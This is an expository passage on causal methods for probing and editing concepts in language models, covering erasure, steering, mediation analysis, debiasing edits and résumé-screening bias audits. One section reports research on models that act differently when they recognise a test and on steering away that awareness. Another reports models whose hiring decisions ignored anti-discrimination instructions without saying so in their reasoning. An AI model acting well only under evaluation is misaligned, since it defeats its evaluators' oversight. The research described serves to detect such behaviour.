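The last row shows why probing isn't enough to tell whether a prediction depends on a concept. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information from the final layer did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Accuracy did fall slightly when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase starts from the middle layers.

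By contrast, BERT's predictions depended heavily on part of speech, especially for short grammatical words. When the word was hidden, erasing the 12 part-of-speech classes reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence.

The row for grammatical role is much harder to interpret. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. Restoring the label didn't bring accuracy back, so the erasure must have removed other useful information. Even when accuracy does recover, the test is lenient, because the retrained layer can learn to work around unrelated damage. Attaching labels and retraining also raised accuracy by three to four points without erasure.

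### The same test with LEACE

LEACE allows a much narrower test than INLP because it changes the representations far less. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment with 18 classes, erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class. Word prediction suffered most when INLP was applied at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11.

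This moves the apparent use of part of speech from the middle of the network to near its end. But when Elazar and colleagues compared INLP with random removal at each layer, they also found the largest effect for visible words at layer 11, a loss of 41 points. The LEACE result therefore contradicts INLP's raw scores more than it contradicts the original study.

Five years later, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the final-layer experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Their results show more clearly how much the choice of eraser matters. This table shows word accuracy, which was again 94 percent before erasure.

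| Property erased | INLP (%) | Random control for INLP (%) | LEACE (%) | Random control for LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For the first two properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so INLP provided no evidence that BERT uses them. The original study had found such evidence for the 45 classes, but INLP needed 585 directions in that study and 765 in the replication. LEACE and projection along the differences between class means both passed the random control every time. Restoring the label after either of these methods brought accuracy to about 97 percent for all three properties, while after INLP it reached only 87 percent for grammatical role.

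BERT's final layer therefore does use part of speech, but less than the first study suggested. Erasing the 12 classes lowered performance by 32 points with INLP in 2020 and by 4 points with LEACE. The layer may rely on part of speech somewhat more than the 4-point drop suggests, because LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place.

### Swapping a value instead of deleting it

A fall in accuracy is a crude signal, because almost any damage to a model can cause one. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that predicts a particular mistake. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". A model that treats the verb as part of the clause should choose "are", to agree with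 "officers".

Their method, AlterRep, uses INLP to find eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside. Let $w_i$ be these directions, scaled to length one and pointing towards "inside", and let $h_N$ be the part of the representation $h$ at right angles to all of them. The two altered versions are

$$h^{\text{inside}} = h_N + \alpha\sum_i |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i, \qquad h^{\text{outside}} = h_N - \alpha\sum_i |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i.$$

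The researchers set $\alpha$ to 4, so a component of −0.5 along one direction becomes 2 in the "inside" version and −2 in the "outside" version. They found the directions using only past-tense sentences, where most verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number.

BERT initially gave the wrong verb form a probability of about 8 percent. The "inside" version raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. The "outside" version lowered it by only 2 points, but BERT had little room to improve. In sentences where BERT had initially given the wrong form the higher probability, it lowered that probability by up to 16 points. The interventions had no significant effect on sentences without such a clause, or on those where both nouns had the same number. Random directions caused only small changes that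 didn't fit the predictions.

Probes could detect the clause boundaries at every layer, but only changes in the middle layers had the predicted effects. The directions also worked, though less strongly, on types of relative clause that the researchers hadn't used to find them. These effects are better evidence than a loss of accuracy, since general damage would be unlikely to improve the model's grammar when the change is made in one direction and worsen it when the change is reversed.

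### Turning an edited representation back into text

None of these experiments shows directly what an edit changed. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) translated edited representations back into words. It used a network that turns a short biography into a single vector, and trained an inversion model to do the reverse. The inversion model drafts a text, then repeatedly compares the draft's vector with the target and revises the draft.

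They edited the vectors with LEACE and with MiMiC, a method that gives one group's vectors the same mean and covariance as the other's. After MiMiC changed men's biographies to women's, annotators judged 86 percent of the resulting texts to be about women, compared with 10 percent of the originals. When it changed women's biographies to men's, the share judged to be about men rose from 3 to 82 percent.

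The edits changed more than names and pronouns. When the researchers edited men's biographies towards women's, words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, "hardware" and "enterprise" became less common, and the title "Dr." often changed to "Ms.". Editing women's biographies towards men's made "developer" more common. The edits therefore also altered occupations and stereotypes associated with gender in the data.

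The inversion model makes errors, such as changing numbers and places, even when the vector is unedited. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared word frequencies in reconstructions of edited vectors with those in reconstructions of unedited vectors. This removes the average effect of inversion but can't show whether a particular word in a particular biography changed because of the edit.

### Does a model behave well because it recognises a test?

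Newer language models can often tell a test from real use, so a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. Safety researchers check for this by weakening the model's internal signal that a test is under way and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They often do this by steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They usually derive the vector from paired examples that differ in the property of interest.

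*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* uses a model that researchers trained to act differently in tests. They first trained it on documents describing it as adding type hints (optional labels for data types in Python code) during tests but not in real use. It also learned from them that a certain cue always means a test. Further training reinforced the difference in behavior. Steering made the model act as if it were in real use, even when the cue was present.

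The experiment shows that steering can work when the dependence exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for it in two models that had not been trained to behave differently in tests. If they were hiding a bias towards self-preservation because they recognised the test, suppressing that recognition should have revealed more bias.

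Suppressing Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B's awareness of the test hardly changed its bias score of 56.7 percent. Strengthening that awareness lowered the score to 39.9 percent and raised the rate of phrases such as "being tested" in the model's reasoning from 0.8 to 5.2 percent. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the bias score, from 33.2 percent to 22.4 and 27.0 percent.

The researchers take this as evidence that awareness of the test wasn't hiding the bias. The evidence is weak for Nemotron, because the model rarely mentioned a test and there may have been little awareness to suppress. Awareness doesn't easily explain Qwen's result either, since opposite changes should not both reduce the bias. Random variation or general disruption to the model is a more likely explanation, and the researchers warn that Qwen's scores vary a lot.

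Other findings are mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but that the effect differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and co-workers in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. These results needn't conflict, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can distinguish tests from real use internally while rarely mentioning the difference, and that neither the internal distinction nor what the model says about it reliably predicts how much it affects the model's output.

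### When the erasure is incomplete

A researcher who concludes from any of these experiments that a model does or doesn't use a concept is assuming that the erasure removed all of that concept and nothing else, and that the model could process the altered representation normally.

Complete erasure is rarely certain. INLP and LEACE target linear information, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the word, new probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Erasing the concept at every layer makes it harder to rebuild but still leaves nonlinear traces. *LEACE* points out that, in the worst case, a network could encode a concept in something like a cipher that no practical method would find.

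Incomplete erasure makes a concept seem less important than it is. If predictions don't change, the model may not use the concept, or it may use a form of it that the erasure missed. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trust positive results from AlterRep more than negative ones.

### When the erasure removes something else

Removing too much has the opposite effect. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for LEACE, the groups have means $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1,-0.5)$. Suppose the groups are women and men, the first coordinate reflects pronouns, and the second reflects medical vocabulary. If a classifier's score is just the second coordinate, women average 0.5 and men −0.5. LEACE moves both means to zero, which removes the difference in both coordinates. The test then suggests that the classifier depends on gender, even though changing the pronouns in a biography would not affect its score.

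Neither of the controls from amnesic probing would reveal this error. Removing random directions does less damage because they usually have little to do with medical vocabulary. Restoring the gender label lets a retrained layer recover the difference between the group averages. CausaLM could avoid the error by protecting medical vocabulary as a control concept, but only if someone thought to include it. Whether this classifier "depends on gender" is also partly a matter of definition. It gives women and men different scores on average, even though it doesn't respond to a person's gender as such.

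The same problem affects tests of evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that steering vectors for many properties change how often models comply with harmful requests, because the vectors overlap with a direction that controls refusal. A vector meant to reduce a model's awareness of being tested could therefore change its safety behaviour directly. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features related to flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

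*SteerCheck* (2026) uses a stricter random control, comparing a steering vector with 960 other directions, all scaled to disturb the model's output by the same overall amount. Random directions almost perpendicular to the vector still produced 26.5 percent of its effect, and directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it produced about 70 percent. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, but they show that a large effect doesn't establish that the intended direction caused it.

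### When the altered representation is unfamiliar

An edit can also produce a representation unlike any that real text produces, and the remaining layers may then respond to that difference. Avitan and colleagues' results with LEACE suggest that even a small edit can have this problem. Readers should be unable to tell the gender of a biography's subject once gender has been removed, but after LEACE, annotators judged 66 percent of the women's biographies to be about men and only 8 percent to be unclear. The inversion model may choose "he" when it has no information about gender. If later layers in a classifier do something similar, removing gender from a woman's biography has the same effect as changing her gender to male.

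Larger edits are riskier. AlterRep makes the components it changes four times their original size, although other values of $\alpha$ gave similar results. Strong steering can make a language model produce random text. CausaLM avoids giving a classifier unfamiliar inputs by training a new one on the altered representations, but the new classifier may learn to rely on other clues, so it doesn't show exactly how the original classifier used the concept.

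The most useful safeguard is to predict in advance which outputs should change, and in which direction, and which should stay the same. AlterRep's results passed this check, but the steering results for Qwen did not, because steering reduced the bias whether it suppressed or strengthened the model's awareness of the test.

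## Tracing and editing gender stereotypes inside language models

Researchers can erase a concept from a whole layer, or they can run a narrower experiment that sets a single neuron (one entry of a representation) or attention head to the value it would have had for a slightly different input. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) ran the narrower experiment in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find which parts of GPT-2 produce gender stereotypes. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that", which a model can continue with "he" or "she".

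### Total, direct and indirect effects

The measure of bias is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$y(\text{nurse}) = \frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{The nurse said that})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{The nurse said that})}$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 fits the stereotype. In the researchers' example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent after "nurse", a ratio of 0.14. The counterfactual input replaced "nurse" with "man" in the same prompt, and the ratio rose to 13.1. For professions stereotyped as male, such as "doctor", the researchers substituted "woman" and inverted the ratio.

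Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of such a change by the route it takes. The classic example is a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator. In a language model, the mediator can be a neuron or an attention head. Let $z$ be its value, and let $y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})$ be the ratio for the "nurse" prompt when this one component has its value from the "man" prompt. The three effects are

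$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

Computing the indirect effect of a neuron takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The nurse said that", and the researcher notes the ratio.
2. The model reads "The man said that", and the researcher saves the neuron's value at "man".
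3. The model reads the "nurse" prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the neuron's value at "nurse" with the saved one and notes the new ratio.

If the ratio is 0.2 for "nurse" and 5 for "man", the total effect is 5/0.2 − 1 = 24. If changing one neuron in the third run raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, its indirect effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. For the direct effect, the prompt contains "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. If the ratio is then 4.9, the direct effect is 4.9/0.2 − 1 = 23.5. The two effects add up to the total here, but in a nonlinear network they don't have to.

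Causal tracing of facts, which ROME's creators developed later, works similarly but uses noise instead of a second meaningful prompt.

### What mediation analysis found in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues combined 169 professions with 17 sentence templates. They also used Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", for example, the continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype and "was screaming" doesn't. The counterfactual input changes "she" to "he". These are the average total effects:

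| Model | Weights (millions) | Professions | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 130.9 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 116.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.05 |

The researchers concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias results support this better than the results for professions, which combine stereotypes with ordinary knowledge of pronouns. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still write "he" after "man". If its ratio for "man" were 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1 even without the stereotype.

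A few components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads that the researchers' search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Changing about 4 percent of the neurons had the same effect as changing all of them, and more than half of that 4 percent were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect.

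The neurons had far more effect together than separately. In GPT-2 small, their individual effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap could arise because the effect is measured with a ratio. In the invented example, eight neurons that each multiply the ratio by 1.5 have separate effects that add up to 4, but together they multiply it by about 25.6, an effect of 24.6. Vig and colleagues report, however, that their findings held with other measures. The attention heads acted mostly independently, and their separate effects added up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect.

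These results are for small models from 2019 and earlier. The pattern for attention heads also appeared in two other models that predict the next word, but results for BERT and similar models were mixed. No other model had quite the same distribution of neurons.

Later studies disagree about where bias is located. *What Changed?* (2022) repeated the analysis on debiased versions of GPT-2. The neurons with the largest effects were again in the first two layers, but the most important attention heads differed between models. According to the review in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), most studies find biased heads and neurons in the last layers, including one study that placed GPT-2's biased heads in its last four layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) swapped activations between prompts that differed in gender-associated language features and found the largest effects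 in the early layers.

These studies define bias differently and use different interventions, so their results may all be correct for what each one measured. But none of them reliably shows where to edit a model.

### BiasEdit

*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method meant to remove stereotypes by editing a language model's weights. The method uses StereoSet, a dataset in which each sentence has three versions. For example, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be completed with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the opposite) or "fish" (nonsense).

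BiasEdit trains small editor networks, similar to those in MEND, to write weight changes that minimise

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s\,\|\,P_a) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_a\,\|\,P_s) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m^{\text{old}}\,\|\,P_m).$$

$P_s$, $P_a$ and $P_m$ are the edited model's predictions for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless versions, and $P_m^{\text{old}}$ is the original model's prediction for the meaningless one. The first two terms make the model treat "soft" and "determined" alike. The last term, a retention loss, keeps the prediction for "fish" unchanged. In the main experiments, the editors changed only the second matrix of the feed-forward block in one to three of the last layers.

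Two scores measure the result. The stereotype score is the share of items for which the stereotyped version is more probable than its opposite, and the ideal is 50 percent. The language modelling score is the share of comparisons in which a meaningful version is more probable than the nonsense version. The table shows both scores for gender.

| Model | Stereotype score before (%) | After (%) | Language modelling before (%) | After (%) |
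|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 | 49.4 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.3 | 48.6 | 94.6 | 89.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 46.2 | 93.6 | 84.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3 | 49.2 | 95.8 | 82.4 |

The edits also brought the scores for race to between 51 and 56 percent. On Llama3, the best older method Xu and colleagues tried reduced the gender score only to 65.5 percent and lowered the language modelling score by 40 points.

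BiasEdit harms language modelling more than Xu and colleagues suggest when they describe the effect as little to none. Llama3 ranked nonsense above a meaningful sentence in 4 percent of comparisons before the edit and in almost 18 percent afterwards. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which presents a rival method, also criticises BiasEdit for this decline. The objective may be partly responsible, because it makes the two meaningful sentences equally likely but does not stop both from becoming less likely. The retention loss still helps a great deal, since without it GPT-2's language modelling score fell by 52 to 62 points. Scores on broader tests of ability mostly changed little, although Llama3 lost about five points on a reading comprehension test.

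The stereotype scores also seem to measure reliability more than generality. At test time, the editors compute weight changes from batches of the test sentences, and the researchers average the scores over these edits. To test generality, they replaced words such as "soft" with synonyms. The synonyms alone lowered the unedited Llama3's gender score from 72 to 45 percent, which left little measured bias to remove. On the same test, BiasEdit moved Mistral's gender score away from the ideal, from 48 to 58 percent.

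Xu and colleagues also adapted causal tracing to locate bias in GPT-2 medium. The tracing identified feed-forward blocks in the lower layers, but edits to the upper layers did less damage. Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, as it was for facts.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) independently tested BiasEdit on ten models. They used StereoSet items in which one sentence follows another. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for instance, the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, and the alternative is that he went to college and is a teacher. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 percent of runs, more often than prompting (45 percent) or projecting out a bias direction in one layer (35 percent). Its results also varied the most. Any fall in the score counted as a success, even if it took the score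 far below 50 percent.

Their combined score multiplies the language modelling score by $\min(s, 100-s)/50$, where $s$ is the stereotype score. Across the four techniques they tested, it improved significantly for the targeted kind of bias in only 20.6 percent of cases. It worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of the checks on other kinds of bias, such as checking for profession bias after an edit against racial bias.

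### Why debiasing edits transfer poorly

Standard methods for editing facts can also change which of two sentences a model rates as more likely. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited LLaMA-2-7B to make the less stereotyped sentence of a pair more likely. They used only pairs for which the original model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. They then compared rewordings of both sentences.

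| Method | Edited sentence beats the stereotype (%) | Edited sentence beats its rewordings (%) | Rewordings of the edited sentence beat those of the stereotype (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 91.7 | 81.4 | 6.2 |
| ROME | 95.8 | 94.6 | 5.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.2 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| SERAC | 99.3 | 98.0 | 2.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The edits made one particular sentence very likely but didn't teach the model to favour other sentences with the same meaning. One difficulty is that the text to be learned averages about ten tokens, only a few of which carry the stereotype, whereas a new fact is often one or two tokens. Training on just the most informative words raised the success rate of finetuning after all 929 edits from 40 to 71 percent, but hardly helped with rewordings.

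The test in the last column is very strict, however. To pass, a model must give all three rewordings of the edited sentence a higher probability than any of the three rewordings of the stereotype. If the six were in random order, this would happen one time in twenty, so a model with no preference would usually fail. The low scores are good evidence that the edits don't generalise, but they don't measure how much of the stereotype remains.

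Sequential edits damaged the model, as they usually do. After all the ROME edits, LLaMA-2's score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, fell from 69 to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Its score on CrowS-Pairs, another set of stereotyped sentence pairs, fell from 66.9 to 47.5 percent, close to the ideal of 50. But a model that ranks sentences at random would also score about 50, so at least part of the apparent improvement may be a result of the damage. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) similarly warns that a low bias score does not necessarily mean a model is capable or useful.

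In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that tries to depend less on exact wording by describing stereotypes as general concepts. They train a low-rank adapter to weaken the link between these concepts and the model's output. The adapter is active only when the input resembles one of the concepts; otherwise the original model answers. They report less gender bias in three models across several test formats, with competitive performance on unrelated tasks.

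### When editing a fact makes bias worse

Edits not meant to reduce bias can also affect how a model writes about people. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) edited facts such as a person's gender, citizenship or field of work, then checked what else had changed. Before any edit, GPT-J identified the person's field of work correctly in 24 percent of cases. After an edit to gender, this fell to 17 percent with constrained finetuning, 7 percent with MEMIT and 2 percent with MEND. A person's gender doesn't determine their profession, so accuracy should have stayed the same.

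After MEND changed one person's citizenship to an African or Asian country, GPT-J also became less confident about the citizenship of Black and East Asian people who actually were citizens of countries on those continents. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries.

Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. Sexism in the texts increased significantly after edits to gender, and xenophobia, racism and classism increased after edits to citizenship. After one edit changed the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender, the model described him as "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women may need this kind of edit, so the errors could lead a model to write dehumanising text about them.

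General damage from editing can't easily explain these results, because edits to field of work caused no significant increase in any of the flaws. But most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits replaced a European country with an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one, so the study can't establish whether edits in the opposite direction would cause similar harm. Standard locality scores wouldn't reveal this harm, because they count every unwanted change equally.

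### What sentence pairs miss

Because the stereotype score is an average over many sentence pairs, a model can score 50 percent without treating any pair equally, by strongly favouring the stereotype in half of them and its opposite in the other half. CrowS-Pairs also focuses on American stereotypes, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark's short, isolated sentences can't capture bias that depends on context.

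Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether short bias tests predict how models behave in longer writing. In *Bias in Language Models*, they had seven models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. They counted how often the person was male or female and applied the same three measures of bias to these texts and to short prompts.

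Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-weight model was the least biased on all three short tests. In the longer texts, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from choosing a model at random. Results were also inconsistent across the three writing tasks, so a good result in one is little indication of a good result in another. The study covers only gender and occupation in a few models that are now old.

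Other evidence is more favourable to short tests. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that bias in a pretrained model carried over strongly when researchers prompted it to do a task. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with weak links in studies of word embeddings and finetuned models but stronger links in some studies of prompting and summarisation. Most of that research concerns generated text rather than decisions about people, such as which applicants to interview.

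## Finding and reducing bias in résumé screening

A researcher can test a model that screens résumés for bias by changing an applicant's name and seeing whether the model's decision to interview the applicant changes. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the same design to test employers in a study published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, giving some applicants typically White names and others typically Black names. Otherwise identical résumés received 50 percent more callbacks with the White names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

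Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put language models in the employer's place. They gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants with the same education and work history, and each model answered "yes" or "no" to an interview. Only pairs with different decisions affect the gap. If a model accepts only the White-named applicant in $b$ of $n$ pairs and only the Black-named one in $c$, then

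$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443 among 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

Employers already use such software. Gao and colleagues report a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that the screening company Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Leaving the final decision to a person may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred certain races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

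### What a changed name stands for

A name swap is a much smaller change than a different race or gender would be. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a stricter standard. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the person's other observed features, $U$ the background factors that $A$ doesn't influence, and $\hat Y_{g}$ the prediction the person would receive as a member of group $g$. For someone in group $a$ with features $x$, the predictor is counterfactually fair if every other group $g$ and every outcome $y$ satisfy

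$$P(\hat Y_{g}=y\mid x,a) = P(\hat Y_{a}=y\mid x,a).$$

To check this, one infers $U$ from what is known about the person, changes $A$, and recalculates everything that depends on $A$, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is $X = U + A$, where $U$ is aggressiveness and $A$ is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. A driver with $U=1$ would have $X=1$ outside the group and $X=2$ inside it. An insurer that sets prices by $X$ alone would charge the same driver more for belonging to the group. An insurer that also knows $A$ can calculate $X-A$, which is 1 in both cases. In this example, the insurer therefore has to use group membership to set fair prices.

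A résumé audit changes the name and leaves the other features, $X$, unchanged. Suppose a screening model ignores names but marks down career breaks, and being a woman makes a career break more likely. The model would pass the name-swap test but fail the counterfactual test, which also accounts for gender's effect on $X$.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender. An audit measures the model's response to a name, regardless of which of these traits the model infers from it.

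### Bias that returns in realistic prompts

Earlier audits had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for simple prompts, then tested prompts closer to real hiring conditions. They used 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and tried four anti-bias instructions with every model. The realistic prompts added a company's name, locations and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

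With the simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. Adding text about Meta to the prompts raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 to 11 percentage points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all tests, the gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

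The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them, so models that favoured those groups were not doing what the employer had asked.

A prompt's effect was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the selective hiring requirement.

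The model's written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the demographic signal. Some close decisions may change by chance, so the signal may not explain all 63, but the reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of them. One of these résumés described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. The model chose to interview the candidate under the name Tamika Williams because the skills seemed transferable, but rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, partly for having mostly government and military experience.

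*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated search for unstated biases in models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The search reports a bias when changing an attribute significantly alters a model's decisions but the model's reasoning rarely mentions that attribute.

### Affine concept editing

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. Affine concept editing, which other researchers had developed to study how models refuse requests, moves an activation's component along a concept direction to a fixed neutral value. At each layer, the procedure for race or gender is as follows:

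1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as applicants with typically White and typically Black names. Average the activations over all tokens to get the group means $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each entry by that entry's standard deviation, so that entries with large ordinary variation don't dominate. Scale the result to length one. This is the direction $u$.
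3. Project both means onto $u$ and take the midpoint, $b = \tfrac12(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u)$.
4. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation $v$ at every token with

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

The researchers applied the edit for race and gender together at every layer. If the two group means have projections of 3 and 1 onto $u$, the midpoint is 2, so the edit changes an activation's projection from 2.7 to 2 and leaves its components at right angles to $u$ the same. Deleting the component along $u$ would move the projection to 0, below both group means. This simpler edit worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

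The method resembles LEACE but lacks its guarantee, because dividing by the standard deviations tilts $u$ away from the difference between the means. Suppose the means are $(2,1)$ and $(0,0)$ and the two entries have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The scaled difference is $(1,1)$, and the edit moves the means to $(1.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.75, 0.75)$. These have the same component along $u$ but still differ, so a linear classifier could tell the groups apart. The evidence that the edit works therefore comes from the models' decisions.

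### What the edit changed

In the realistic settings, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points. The directions came from a separate set of short machine-written scenarios, so the edit had to work on longer texts of a different kind.

Editing the models along directions derived from names also reduced bias when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory signalled that a candidate was White. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and this edit removed most of the preference.

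The side effects varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and the share of all candidates that each model would interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Interview rate before (%) | Interview rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
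| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to bias correction. Bias correction can't easily explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising only the lower group would raise the average by 6 points, and closing a gender gap of the same size in the same way would add another 6. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

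### An earlier edit that depended on the prompt

A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had reported much weaker transfer in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on fictional applicants with typically Asian, Black, Latino or White names. In the university admissions task, Gemma accepted 62 percent of the White applicants and 50 percent of the Black ones. Telling it not to discriminate made the bias worse or led it to reject nearly everyone.

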